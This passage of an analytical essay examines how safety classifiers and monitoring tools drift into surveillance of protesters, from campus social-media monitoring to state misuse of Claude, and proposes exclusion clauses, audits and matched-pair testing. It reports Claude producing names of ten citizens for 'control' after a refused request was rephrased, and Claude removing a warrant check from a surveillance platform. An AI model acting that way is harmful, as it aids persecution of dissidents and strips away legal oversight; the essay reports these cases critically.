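At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), a Social Sentinel employee entered keywords to find posts about the demonstrations over Silent Sam, a Confederate statue that activists pulled down in August 2018. The Daily Tar Heel's *University used social media monitoring in Silent Sam and pro-choice protests* (2022) adds that in 2017 officials' emails had listed the names of staff, faculty and alumni who tweeted about the statue, along with their graduation years, which police don't need when planning for a crowd.

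UNC police may have bought Social Sentinel, a safety product, to continue monitoring protesters, rather than drifting into that use later. In 2015, before the purchase, they had asked a state agency to monitor protesters on both sides of the abortion debate with a different tool, Geofeedia. The agency tracked hashtags including #feminist and #studentsforlife. In 2016, civil liberties lawyers revealed that police had used Geofeedia on Black Lives Matter protesters, and the big platforms restricted Geofeedia's access to their data. UNC then signed with Social Sentinel for $24,500 a year. According to The Daily Tar Heel, the police wrote that geofencing for specific events was one of the features that persuaded them.

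The case of North Carolina A&T, a historically Black university, is more ambiguous. A cheerleader had said her coaches mishandled her rape complaint, and students were protesting. In February 2019 a Social Sentinel employee suggested a long list of related keywords to the university's social media manager, who replied, "Yes, please add these in." The university denies monitoring the protests and says the email was an attempt to sell it an extra feature, which it declined. The reporters found no evidence that the feature cost extra. But the university also said it used the basic service to manage its reputation, which is a very different purpose from preventing suicides.

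### What the company and the colleges said

Margolis said publicly that "targeting and surveilling individuals or groups is not OK", while his company's representatives told colleges that the service could help with "forestalling" protests. At least four colleges received a paper on using social media to gather intelligence about demonstrations, in which the company promised insight into "leaders or agitators who may want a confrontation with law enforcement".

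Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, called the investigation inaccurate, speculative and "significantly outdated". Its chief executive, J.P. Guilbault, would not comment on anything before the purchase, but said that the service could not monitor protests and that "the word protest is not even in our engines". The claim about the engines could be true of the built-in model without answering the complaint, because a customer could type a protest's name into a list without changing the model.

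In 2015 the company sent the University of North Texas a draft rule against monitoring protests, except when they threatened public safety. The reporters could not find out whether the university adopted it. They contacted every college they knew had used the service, and none of those that replied had rules written specifically for the service.

Several colleges defended the monitoring by saying that the posts were public. The police chief of North Central Texas College confirmed that "protests" was one of the terms her department watched for, and said, "We don't take sides." Anyone could have read the posts, but an officer searching by hand would have read far fewer and probably would not have kept them.

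A college's name on the customer list is not evidence that it watched protesters. Duke University says in The Duke Chronicle's *Duke uses AI tool to monitor online threats, denies tracking student activity* (2022) that it received a few threat alerts a year and never monitored protests or individuals. The published documents do not contradict this.

### How well it found real danger

A second story on Social Sentinel, Pulitzer Center's *The Black Box* (2022), examined more than 4,200 posts that the service had flagged to four colleges between 2015 and 2019. The reporters judged that none contained an imminent, serious threat, so these posts don't support the claim that the service saved lives, which would be its best defence. One flagged post advertised a fishing tournament where the prizes included a spear gun, and another told Barack Obama to go away.

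If one alert in 1,400 had been a real emergency, a random sample of 4,200 would have had about a 5% chance of containing none. These posts were not a random sample, and reporters reading old tweets can misjudge them. But the police chief at the University of North Texas, who liked the service, also estimated that 99.9% of its alerts needed no action. North Carolina A&T put its false positives at about 90%.

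Some colleges said alerts had pointed them to students with mental health problems. David Perry, who ran the police at Florida State and later at UNC, credited the service with saving a student's life. Perry had produced marketing material for the company, and the reporters could not confirm his account. They found no case in which the service had demonstrably saved a student, though a prevented suicide is hard to prove.

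The feature that lets police follow a protest organiser can also have a legitimate use, such as following a possible gunman. In 2018 tweets by Robbie Robinson, a former Arizona State University football player, worried athletics staff, and university police entered his details into the monitoring service. It then flagged a tweet in which he mentioned trying to get a gun and shooting up the stadium. Few police chiefs would have ignored that tweet, though Robinson says he was describing past suicidal thoughts. More than 60 officers surrounded his building. No one found a gun, but he spent nearly seven months in jail.

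A tool that rarely finds attackers may be especially likely to be put to other uses, because the people who pay for it will want some other benefit. This is a guess about motives, but UNC's records are consistent with it. Every use of the service recorded in the documents UNC released was to monitor protests. In 2020, neither UNC's police chief nor its chancellor could name a case in which the service had prevented violence.

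### How the monitoring came to light

Ari Sen, one of the reporters, was a UNC student when activists at the statue told him they felt they were on a list. It took him and his colleague Derêka Bennett three years of records requests to show that other colleges were monitoring protests too. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes how they collected more than 56,000 pages. One college quoted them $40,000 for its records, and some said they had no records, though other documents showed they did. A private company, unlike a public university, would not have had to answer such requests.

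After the first story, a state legislator opened an inquiry and UNC ended its contract. UNC Asheville had already let its own contract lapse, but Malote reports in *Bulldogs under surveillance* that the school's staff would keep watching public posts for threats.

Ending a contract also doesn't settle what happens to data the vendor already holds. In 2026, US senators Hassan and Banks wrote to Navigate360 to ask about a cyberattack on the company. News coverage linked the attack to an anonymous tip app, not to Social Sentinel. Even so, strangers may have obtained students' reports about one another, which the company had collected for safety.

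### Companies that watch their critics

AI companies now face protests themselves. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), an article in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, relies mainly on a podcast interview and a job posting. A second article by Boguslaw covers firms that sell reports on opposition to AI and data centres. He often claims more than his documents show.

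| Evidence | What it contains | How the article describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast with Anthropic security managers | An alert that a protest would start early, which let staff reroute an executive | Part of a "surveillance architecture" |
| The same podcast | A goal of "predictive and preventative" threat management | "Pre-crime policing" |
| Anthropic job posting | "Activism" in a list of global threats to track and investigate | "Plans to surveil dissent" |
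| Email from the intelligence firm RANE to a US energy regulator | An offer to assess rising "anti-technology sector sentiment" | "Dossiers about critics" |

Samdesk, which sells warnings about events that may disrupt its customers, told Anthropic about 60 minutes ahead that the protest's organisers had changed their timing, and staff took the executive in through a hotel's service entrance. Nothing in the quoted interview suggests that Anthropic identified any protester. The protesters lost the chance to confront the executive, but they could still protest.

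The job posting is more troubling because it lists activism alongside terrorism and crime. The list also includes geopolitical instability, so being on it does not mean that Anthropic considers activists criminals. It is unclear from the posting whether an employee hired to track "activism" would check the dates of marches or compile files on the people who organise them.

Boguslaw also cites Anthropic's July 2026 statement to *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", which is the closest thing in the article to a risk list. It matters a great deal whether someone can be tracked through this process for organising peaceful protests, but no public evidence settles that.

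His phrase "pre-crime" is a poor fit for one of his main examples. Anthropic reported a man to the police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later said he was joking, but a death threat can itself be a crime. A fairer complaint is that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, so they had to take its word for what he wrote. Common Dreams stretched the phrase further by reporting that the advertised job would use a "pre-crime" approach, which is not in the quoted text of the posting.

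Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. According to the summary of a Turkish article, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), the company rejects the allegations.

The documents about private intelligence firms mostly concern public opinion, not named individuals. Boguslaw shows that RANE offered its report to the regulator in March 2025, but does not show that the regulator bought it. In a May 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts discussed protests by artists, unions and laid-off workers, and warned that some anti-technology and environmental groups had a history of violent extremism. Kroll, a much larger firm, advertises "risk intelligence" on activism and labour tensions to data centre operators.

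A July 2026 report by Liferaft, another monitoring firm, comes closest to treating dissent as a danger. Liferaft analysed thousands of posts about AI executives and data centres, and warned of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric", because this is how movements organise. Attackers sometimes coordinate, but residents make the same shift in ordinary politics when they stop complaining separately and start a campaign against a data centre.

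### The case for protective security

The people these firms protect face real danger. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives* reports that the incident ended without violence. Futurism reports that an Indianapolis councilman said someone had fired a dozen bullets at his house and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

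An employer that ignored such events would be failing its staff. Guards need to know when and where a crowd will gather and to recognise anyone who has made threats, but they rarely need the names of everyone in the crowd. A security team that collects the names anyway has taken the first step towards drift in use, because the data will be there when somebody at the company wants to know which local residents oppose its next data centre.

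Such a file could also reach the government. Boguslaw cites a *Wired* report that US federal agencies have begun to use a category called "anti-tech extremism". An agency looking for people who fit that category could find a company's list of critics useful, even if the company made the list only to plan safe routes for its executives.

### Governments that ask a model to find dissidents

Some operators aim to find dissidents from the start, as the police did with the Xinjiang platform. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that used Claude and that the company disrupted between January and July.

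In one case, a user who was probably a contractor for Chinese government clients told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst". The user gave it 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles every day. Claude scored the articles by political sensitivity and turned them into briefings for officials. Some of the briefings recommended enforcement.

In a separate Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control". Control could mean intercepting people before they could file a petition, summoning them for coercive interviews, or watching their movements and messages.

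An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The unit fed a central database in which each person's file had fields for beliefs and criminal record, and a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it helped with much of the software.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. A new search cost little money, and an officer no longer had to persuade a judge before running one.

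These cases are good evidence that AI reduces the labor surveillance requires. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each of the Iranian unit's tweets would need about 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks. Anthropic reports that one Chinese religious affairs unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

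Cheap software also replaces people who might have refused or told a journalist, such as the staff who would have labelled examples for an older classifier. Claude sometimes refused, but the user who wanted the ten names got them by asking again.

The operators in these cases wanted to find dissidents, so their category included dissent from the beginning, as Cartwright's "drapetomania" did. For that reason, these cases provide very little evidence on whether a company running a suicide classifier would drift into political surveillance by accident. They do show that a company that wanted to conduct such surveillance would no longer face major technical obstacles.

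Anthropic chose which cases to publish and has a commercial interest in looking vigilant, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. It had only low or medium confidence in some of its conclusions about who was behind the accounts. But its admissions that Claude complied with some of these requests are more credible because they embarrass the company.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but this did not always end the surveillance. Klein said that some operators had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards hindered them. The Malian platform already ran on local models, so the ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform.

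Anthropic found these operations by monitoring what its users ask Claude. This kind of monitoring can end up targeting dissent, but here it exposed governments that were hunting dissidents. If a government runs an open model on its own computers, no outside company will see whose names it enters.

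## Legal and institutional safeguards

Many of the safeguards people now propose for risk classifiers resemble the rules against political diagnosis that psychiatrists and judges began writing in the 1970s. The simplest is an exclusion clause, which states within a definition that political or social nonconformity alone does not meet that definition. The clause is meant to keep the definition from drifting.

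### Exclusion clauses in psychiatry

The American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) has included a clause distinguishing social deviance from mental disorder since its third edition. Under the fifth edition, political, religious or sexual deviance and conflicts with society are not mental disorders "unless the deviance or conflict results from a dysfunction in ...".

Aftab and Rashed (2020), in *Mental Disorder and Social Deviance*, trace the clause partly to the dispute over whether homosexuality was an illness. They point out that the clause depends on the word "dysfunction", which the manual never defines. Kenneth Kendler, who helped lead work on the fifth edition, explained that a mental system has a dysfunction when it "is not doing what it is supposed to do". Psychiatrists who treated homosexuality as an illness believed this about their patients' sexual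 orientation, and a Soviet psychiatrist could have said the same about the judgment of a man who gave up his career to hand out leaflets.

The philosopher Jerome Wakefield proposed a stricter test, which defines a dysfunction as a mechanism's failure to do what it evolved to do. But scientists know too little about how the mind evolved to apply this test, so clinicians have to rely on visible signs, and their social assumptions influence how they interpret those signs.

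The clause probably has little effect on ordinary diagnoses. Experts preparing the manual's fifth edition wrote that nobody had ever used its definition to decide what is a mental disorder. According to Aftab and Rashed, a practising psychiatrist mostly asks how distressed or disabled the patient is. A dissident who has lost his job and friends may well be distressed, so that question would not protect him.

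Principle 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Principles for the Protection of Persons with Mental Illnesses* (1991) is stricter because it says, without exception, that nonconformity with a community's political values "shall never be a determining factor" in a diagnosis. It also forbids classifying a person as mentally ill except for purposes directly related to mental illness, so a classification can't be reused for something else. A similar rule for software would bar an employer from giving managers a suicide-prevention tool's list of distressed strikers, even if everyone on the list was in fact distressed.

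A psychiatrist can still get around Principle 4 by treating nonconformity as one factor among several. Governments may also limit the rights in the document by law where public safety or order requires it. This exception could be used against dissidents, since Soviet courts regarded political offences as a danger to society. MDWiki's *Principles for the Protection of Persons with Mental Illness* notes that the principles are also not legally binding.

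The European Convention on Human Rights binds governments. It allows them to detain "persons of unsound mind", but in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979) the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they cannot detain someone simply because their views or behaviour deviate from prevailing norms. Except in an emergency, governments need objective medical evidence of a true mental disorder. The disorder must be serious enough to require confinement, and they must release the person if it does not persist.

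This part of the ruling did not help Frits Winterwerp. In 1968 a general practitioner examined him for the first time and, the same day, described him as a schizophrenic with "imaginary and Utopian ideas". A later medical declaration listed a "quarrelsome and scheming nature" among his symptoms. Both phrases resemble the language Soviet psychiatrists used about dissidents, though nothing suggests that Winterwerp was one. The Court saw no reason to doubt the medical evidence, which also described serious acts, and found that his illness justified the detention.

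Winterwerp won on procedural grounds. Dutch courts had extended his detention year after year without notifying or hearing him, and a prosecutor had kept three of his four release requests from a judge. According to the Council of Europe's *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*, a 1980 law gave every involuntary patient in the country the right to be heard. The right to a hearing thus has a clearer record of changing practice than the exclusion clause does.

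### Drafting a clause for an AI company

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to promote violent extremism and makes no exception for dissent. It also prohibits helping to disrupt transport systems. An activist who asked Claude to help word a post about a sit-in on railway tracks could break that rule without endangering anyone. Anthropic does make exceptions to other rules, such as for authorised security research and clearly labelled satire.

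An exclusion clause for a policy on violence or extremism could read:

Opposition to a government, a company, a law or prevailing norms is not evidence of violent intent or extremism, however angry or unpopular it is. The same is true of joining a protest or breaking a law without endangering anyone. To confirm a flag, a reviewer must quote something else the user wrote that shows an intention, a threat or a call to injure or endanger people. A political motive does not excuse such statements.

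Under the DSM, a psychiatrist can infer a hidden dysfunction from the deviance itself. The third sentence is meant to avoid this weakness by requiring the reviewer to find separate words and copy them into the record, where someone else can check them.

A Russian case suggests a hard test for these safeguards. The Moscow Times' *Journalist Sent to Mental Hospital Awarded Compensation* (2016) reports that journalist Ruslan Makarov had to undergo a psychiatric evaluation in 2012 after he allegedly said he wanted to kill the governor of the Altai region. The European Court later found that Russia had violated his right to liberty.

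Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "The governor sold our river to his friends. I hope somebody shoots him." Under the clause, the reviewer must ignore the accusation about the river. The second sentence expresses a violent wish but no plan, and people often say such things about politicians, so the reviewer should read on before deciding.

The company should call the police if the user adds, "He leaves at seven and the side gate doesn't lock," but not if he adds, "I'll be outside his office with a banner on Saturday."

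He might instead add, "I went past his house again last night." A stalker could write that, but so could a reporter investigating how the governor paid for the house. The clause prevents the reviewer from treating the user's politics as the deciding evidence, but it does not settle this case.

Critics can fairly object that the clause discards real information, since someone who lingers outside a governor's house is more likely to attack if he hates the governor. Suppose, to use invented figures, that hatred multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. A user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking would rise to about 1 in 1,000, still well below the 1% threshold in the earlier example, so ignoring his hatred would not change the decision. But a user whose other messages already put him at 0.5% would rise to nearly 5%, and the company could miss him because of the clause. The clause therefore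 does the most harm when the other evidence is already fairly strong.

A broader exemption for all political speech would be far more dangerous, because any violent group could use it. This clause does not protect a violent plan hidden in a manifesto. A company would still need a separate rule for propaganda that praises murder without calling for more killing.

The clause can also fail because the software doesn't apply it. One of the small models that Dutta and Banducci tested did much worse with detailed instructions than with short ones. And a company can delete the clause as quickly as it added it, so users would need to see every version of the policy.

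### Letting outsiders examine cases

A reviewer who thinks that every insult is a threat can follow the wording of a good clause and still get cases wrong. To detect this drift in how reviewers apply the clause, someone outside the company has to re-examine individual cases, as American psychiatrists re-examined Soviet patients in 1989.

An outside auditor would need to choose the cases herself, including some that the software never flagged and some that reviewers dismissed. For each case, she would need the whole conversation, the policy in force that day, the score, the reviewer's notes and the action the company took. She would also need to be free to publish her conclusions. In some cases she would need to speak to the user, with his consent, because a transcript cannot show whether what he said was true, for example that police were parked outside his flat.

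This review would be feasible for referrals, since one person spending two hours on each could examine a quarter's worth of OpenAI's referrals in about ten weeks. The main drawback is that another stranger would read the conversations. The company could reduce the loss of privacy by removing names and having the reviewer work on its premises.

Meta's experience is the best evidence that outside review can work. Meta built a Hebrew classifier after BSR reviewed its moderation, and it changed its rule on "shaheed" on the Oversight Board's advice. But Meta had agreed to both reviews. Another company could refuse a review unless a regulator had the power to require it.

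AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators, mostly to study the dangers of the models themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work by the consulting firm that will include testing model safeguards. That testing could cover some classifiers, but checking whether safeguards stop dangerous users does not show whether they also stop harmless ones.

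OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The table compares what a reviewer of users' cases would need with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

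| Needed to review users' cases | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Users' conversations, flagged and unflagged | Selected tests of the models' behaviour, and transcripts from training and testing |
| A free choice of cases | It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides |
| Freedom to publish | It controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
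| Regular reviews over a long period | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |

No evaluator is publicly known to have the access listed in the left-hand column to the classifiers that flag users. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that even for the subject it covers, the pilot appears to give much more restricted access than the "employee level" access Sam Altman promised.

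A company can also weaken a review by restricting what the evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In a review of users' cases, a company could also cite privacy, which would be harder to dispute. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings unredacted. A review of users' cases should have at least these protections.

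### Limits on what a company may do with a flag

Limits on action do not make a classifier more accurate. They reduce the harm of a wrong flag and make drift in use harder.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from voluntarily giving the contents to the government. One exception allows disclosure when a company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires it without delay. In most other cases, police need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause. For some other data, such as a user's name, a subpoena or a court order that requires less evidence is enough.

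Under the emergency exception, a company could report the man who wanted to burn down the ministry only if it believed that people were in danger and that waiting for a warrant would take too long. Concern about damage to the building would not be enough. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's privacy policy, which also mentions harm to property and "other illegal activity".

The Act may not restrict chatbot companies much, though. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people, and it is unclear how far it covers conversations with a machine. It also allows disclosure if the sender or recipient consents. A company could argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy, or that the company itself is the recipient of what they type.

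The Act also requires the attorney general to tell Congress each year the number of accounts whose contents the Justice Department received through emergency disclosures. For investigations that closed without charges, the report must summarise why the company disclosed the messages. OpenAI's count of referrals lacks similar information. But the report to Congress covers only disclosures to the Justice Department, not tips to a local sheriff.

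Companies can also separate the staff who detect dangerous users from those who decide what happens to them, because an engineer who has spent a year building a classifier may be too ready to trust its flags. The separation fails if both teams answer to a manager who wants more referrals. Separation matters most when the company is the possible victim. Anthropic's report about the man who said he had Dario Amodei "in his sights" may have been right, but a company in that position has a strong reason to assume a threat is serious. An outside lawyer on call could make such decisions within an hour.

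Another limit is to require a written reason for each referral that includes the user's words, the rule, the policy version and the name of the person who decided. Reporters learned from the University of North Carolina's emails years later that the police had used a safety product to follow protests, which shows why records matter. A reviewer can still paste the same sentence into every case, so someone has to read the reasons.

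Officials can also pressure companies privately. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, an article by the American free speech group FIRE, describes a letter in which Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE proposes a law that would make federal officials disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content. The public could then find out whether a company had started treating a movement as extremist at an official's request. State officials would be exempt unless their own states passed similar laws.

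### Telling users and hearing their appeals

Users who learn why a company acted against them can explain what they meant, which may reveal that a classifier no longer measures what it was meant to. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules on explaining such decisions. A hosting service that removes or hides a user's content or suspends their account must normally give them a statement of reasons that covers the facts, the law or company rule they allegedly broke, whether software was involved, and how they can challenge the decision.

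All but the smallest online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they may not use software alone to decide those complaints. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who pursue a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most, so the platforms' overall error rate is likely much lower. But the figure shows that an outside body often disagrees with a company's own reviewers.

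Appeals alone tell a company little about how many of its bans were wrong. According to Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, users appealed only about 3.5% of its bans, and it reversed 42,000. If everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won, those 42,000 would be its only mistakes. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as those with one, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, but a wrongly banned protester may also not appeal for fear of drawing attention.

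The DSA protects chatbot users much less than social media users. Its rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they don't cover private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai. The duty to give reasons applies more broadly, but it covers a banned chatbot account only if the service counts as hosting.

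None of these rules requires a company to tell a user that it has reported him to the police. The DSA does require hosting services to tell the authorities if they suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. For a dissenter, a secret referral is worse than a ban, because he cannot correct a mistake he does not know about.

Notice could warn an attacker, who might destroy evidence or act sooner, which is a good reason to delay it. A company could tell the user after 90 days unless a judge extended the period, much as American courts can delay notice of a search. Secrecy is also less useful when the company has already banned the user. Jesse Van Rootselaar could tell that OpenAI had acted against her first account, and she opened another.

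Detailed reasons might also help people avoid detection. A company can limit this by quoting the message and naming the rule without revealing the threshold or the signals its software uses.

### Banning some uses outright

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI regardless of how accurate the system is. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

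The ban is meant to stop police from mistaking a person's characteristics for evidence of a future crime. It would prohibit a police force from scoring people's risk of rioting solely on their age, friends and political activity. It does not cover software that helps officers assess whether someone is involved in a crime when they already have objective, verifiable facts linking that person to it. Such facts could include a written threat to shoot a governor, but not contempt for the governor.

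The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a police force could add an old arrest to its model and argue that the prediction no longer depends on profiling alone. If the arrest came from a protest, the model would still be using the person's politics. The Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, the category in which governments most often place political surveillance. Predictions about places are generally outside the ban too, so the software that sent patrols to particular streets would mostly remain legal.

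It is also unclear how the ban applies to chatbot companies. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban mainly to the police and those acting for them, and exclude businesses that screen customers only to protect their own interests. A company that scores its users to decide whom to report is somewhere between the two. The ban is less than two years old, and there is little evidence yet of how it has changed police practice.

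Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using Claude for predictive policing, for finding content to censor on behalf of a government, or for suggesting whom the police should investigate. Anyone who uses Claude to diagnose a mental health condition must have a qualified person review the result and must tell the person being diagnosed that AI was involved. These rules cover how people use Claude, so they don't govern how Anthropic's own classifiers assess users.

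The company has enforced these bans, for example against the surveillance operations it disclosed in September 2026. But it can change them at any time, and it may negotiate different restrictions with government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A customer with its own open model can ignore the policy.

### When the government itself is the abuser

A government that wants to punish dissent can ignore these rules or repeal them. Russia was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2013, when a Moscow court committed the protester Mikhail Kosenko to a psychiatric hospital. IBTimes UK's *Russia* reports that the commitment was indefinite. Makarov won his case in Strasbourg, but he waited four years and received €500 in damages, plus €1,000 for legal costs.

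In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights delivered 156 judgments on Russia and found at least one violation in 153 of them. These cases concern every kind of abuse. The Court can consider only events up to 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the Convention, so Viktoria Petrova, the anti-war defendant, cannot take her 2023 treatment order to the Court.

This objection shows that an exclusion clause will not stop a dictatorship. It is weaker where officials usually obey the courts, because a government there can only remove a safeguard openly, which gives its opponents a chance to object.

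Deleting data is one of the few precautions that can outlast a change of government, because no later law can make a company hand over a list it no longer has. A company could, for example, erase the names and conversations behind dismissed flags after 90 days. But it might then fail to notice a dangerous user who returned after six months, and an outside examiner would have to review a sample of the dismissed cases within the 90 days. The company could then keep the examiner's findings and the totals without the names.

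## Testing and designing classifiers so that they spare dissent

Engineers can test whether a classifier applies an exclusion clause or flags protesters anyway. They already use most of the methods in this table for other purposes, such as finding racial bias, but using them to protect dissent is largely a proposal.

| Step | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score matched pairs of messages | Researchers swap race, sex or religion | Swap political targets and causes |
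| 2. Re-score a fixed set of messages before each release | Software teams re-run old tests | Fill the set with lawful dissent |
| 3. Record every change to the policy, model and threshold | Software teams keep version histories | Let an outside examiner read the record |
| 4. Relabel old cases blind | Researchers hide earlier labels from raters | Check whether reviewers' standards have moved |
| 5. Sample unflagged messages | Statisticians estimate misses this way | Take more of the sample from just below the threshold |
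| 6. Set a threshold for each action | Companies show helplines more readily than they call the police | Publish the rule for each action |
| 7. Restrict and log searches | Companies do this for sensitive data | Block searches outside the stated purpose |
| 8. Publish the results | Many AI developers do this for their models | Report false positives on political messages |

### Building matched pairs

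A matched-pair test compares a classifier's scores on two messages that differ only in political content or target. An engineer might start with pairs like these:

| What changes | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Political or private target | "The ministry has robbed us for years. I want them all out." | "The letting agency has robbed us for years. I want them all out." |
| Party | "Republicans make me sick." | "Democrats make me sick." |
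| Cause | "I'll be at the gate every day until that clinic closes." | "I'll be at the gate every day until that clinic reopens." |
| Party, with a threat | "I'm going to shoot the Labour councillor on Monday." | "I'm going to shoot the Conservative councillor on Monday." |

A good violence classifier would flag both messages in the last pair and none of the others. The test should include threats because a company could otherwise reduce false positives by training the classifier to ignore threats against one side. The engineer then compares false-positive rates. If the classifier flags 30 of 10,000 harmless messages about ministries and 10 of the 10,000 matching messages about letting agencies, the gap is 0.2 percentage points.

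Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used this method to test how four current language models detect hate speech. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test set, and filled in each one with seven different groups in turn, including women, Muslims and immigrants. All four models were more than 95% accurate, averaged over hateful and harmless statements. But one of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

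Their results also show why the wording has to match across groups. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, much of this difference disappeared. Eight of the model's 13 errors involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. An engineer who compared real posts about two political parties could likewise mistake a difference in wording for political bias in the classifier if one party's supporters swore more.

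The two messages must also mean the same thing apart from the swap. "Let's storm the palace" and "Let's storm the dance floor" differ by one phrase, but only the first could describe a coup. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues built 34 neutral word pairs to avoid this problem in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), their audit of commercial moderation services. A company should have its pairs checked by people who did not write them, preferably people with different politics.

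The closest existing test of political content is *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025). They put different short introductions before the same 5,000 harmless comments from news websites, saying that someone had made the comment in a discussion about politics, Democrats, Republicans or something neutral. The table shows how much each political introduction raised the share of comments that models called toxic, compared with the neutral one.

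| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 points | +0.90 points | +0.60 points |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

These are old models, and the researchers tried only one form of introduction. Calling a comment toxic is also much less serious than calling its author dangerous. But the test shows that merely mentioning politics can get a harmless comment flagged. Even a gap of 0.26 percentage points would add about 62,000 wrongful flags if it applied to one message from each of the 24 million angry political users in the earlier example.

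Filtering out swear words would not solve the problem. About half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o wrongly called toxic contained no offensive words.

### How many messages a test needs

Small gaps require large tests. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the false-positive rates for two kinds of message. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about

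*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

harmless messages of each kind. The 5% level means that if the two rates were really equal, the test would wrongly report a difference about one time in 20. For rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the part in square brackets is 0.00399 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so *n* is about 7,800. Telling 1% from 5% takes only about 280.

If the engineer tests only 500 messages of each kind, and the true false-positive rates are 0.1% for ordinary messages and 0.3% for political ones, she should expect an average of 0.5 flags among the ordinary messages and 1.5 among the political ones. There is a 38% chance that the political messages will get no more flags than the ordinary ones. Even if the political messages got five flags and the ordinary ones none, the difference would not be statistically significant. She could truthfully report that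 she had found no evidence of bias, even though political messages were three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

If a classifier flags none of 500 harmless messages, its false-positive rate could still be up to about 0.6%, so a test with no flags is not very reassuring.

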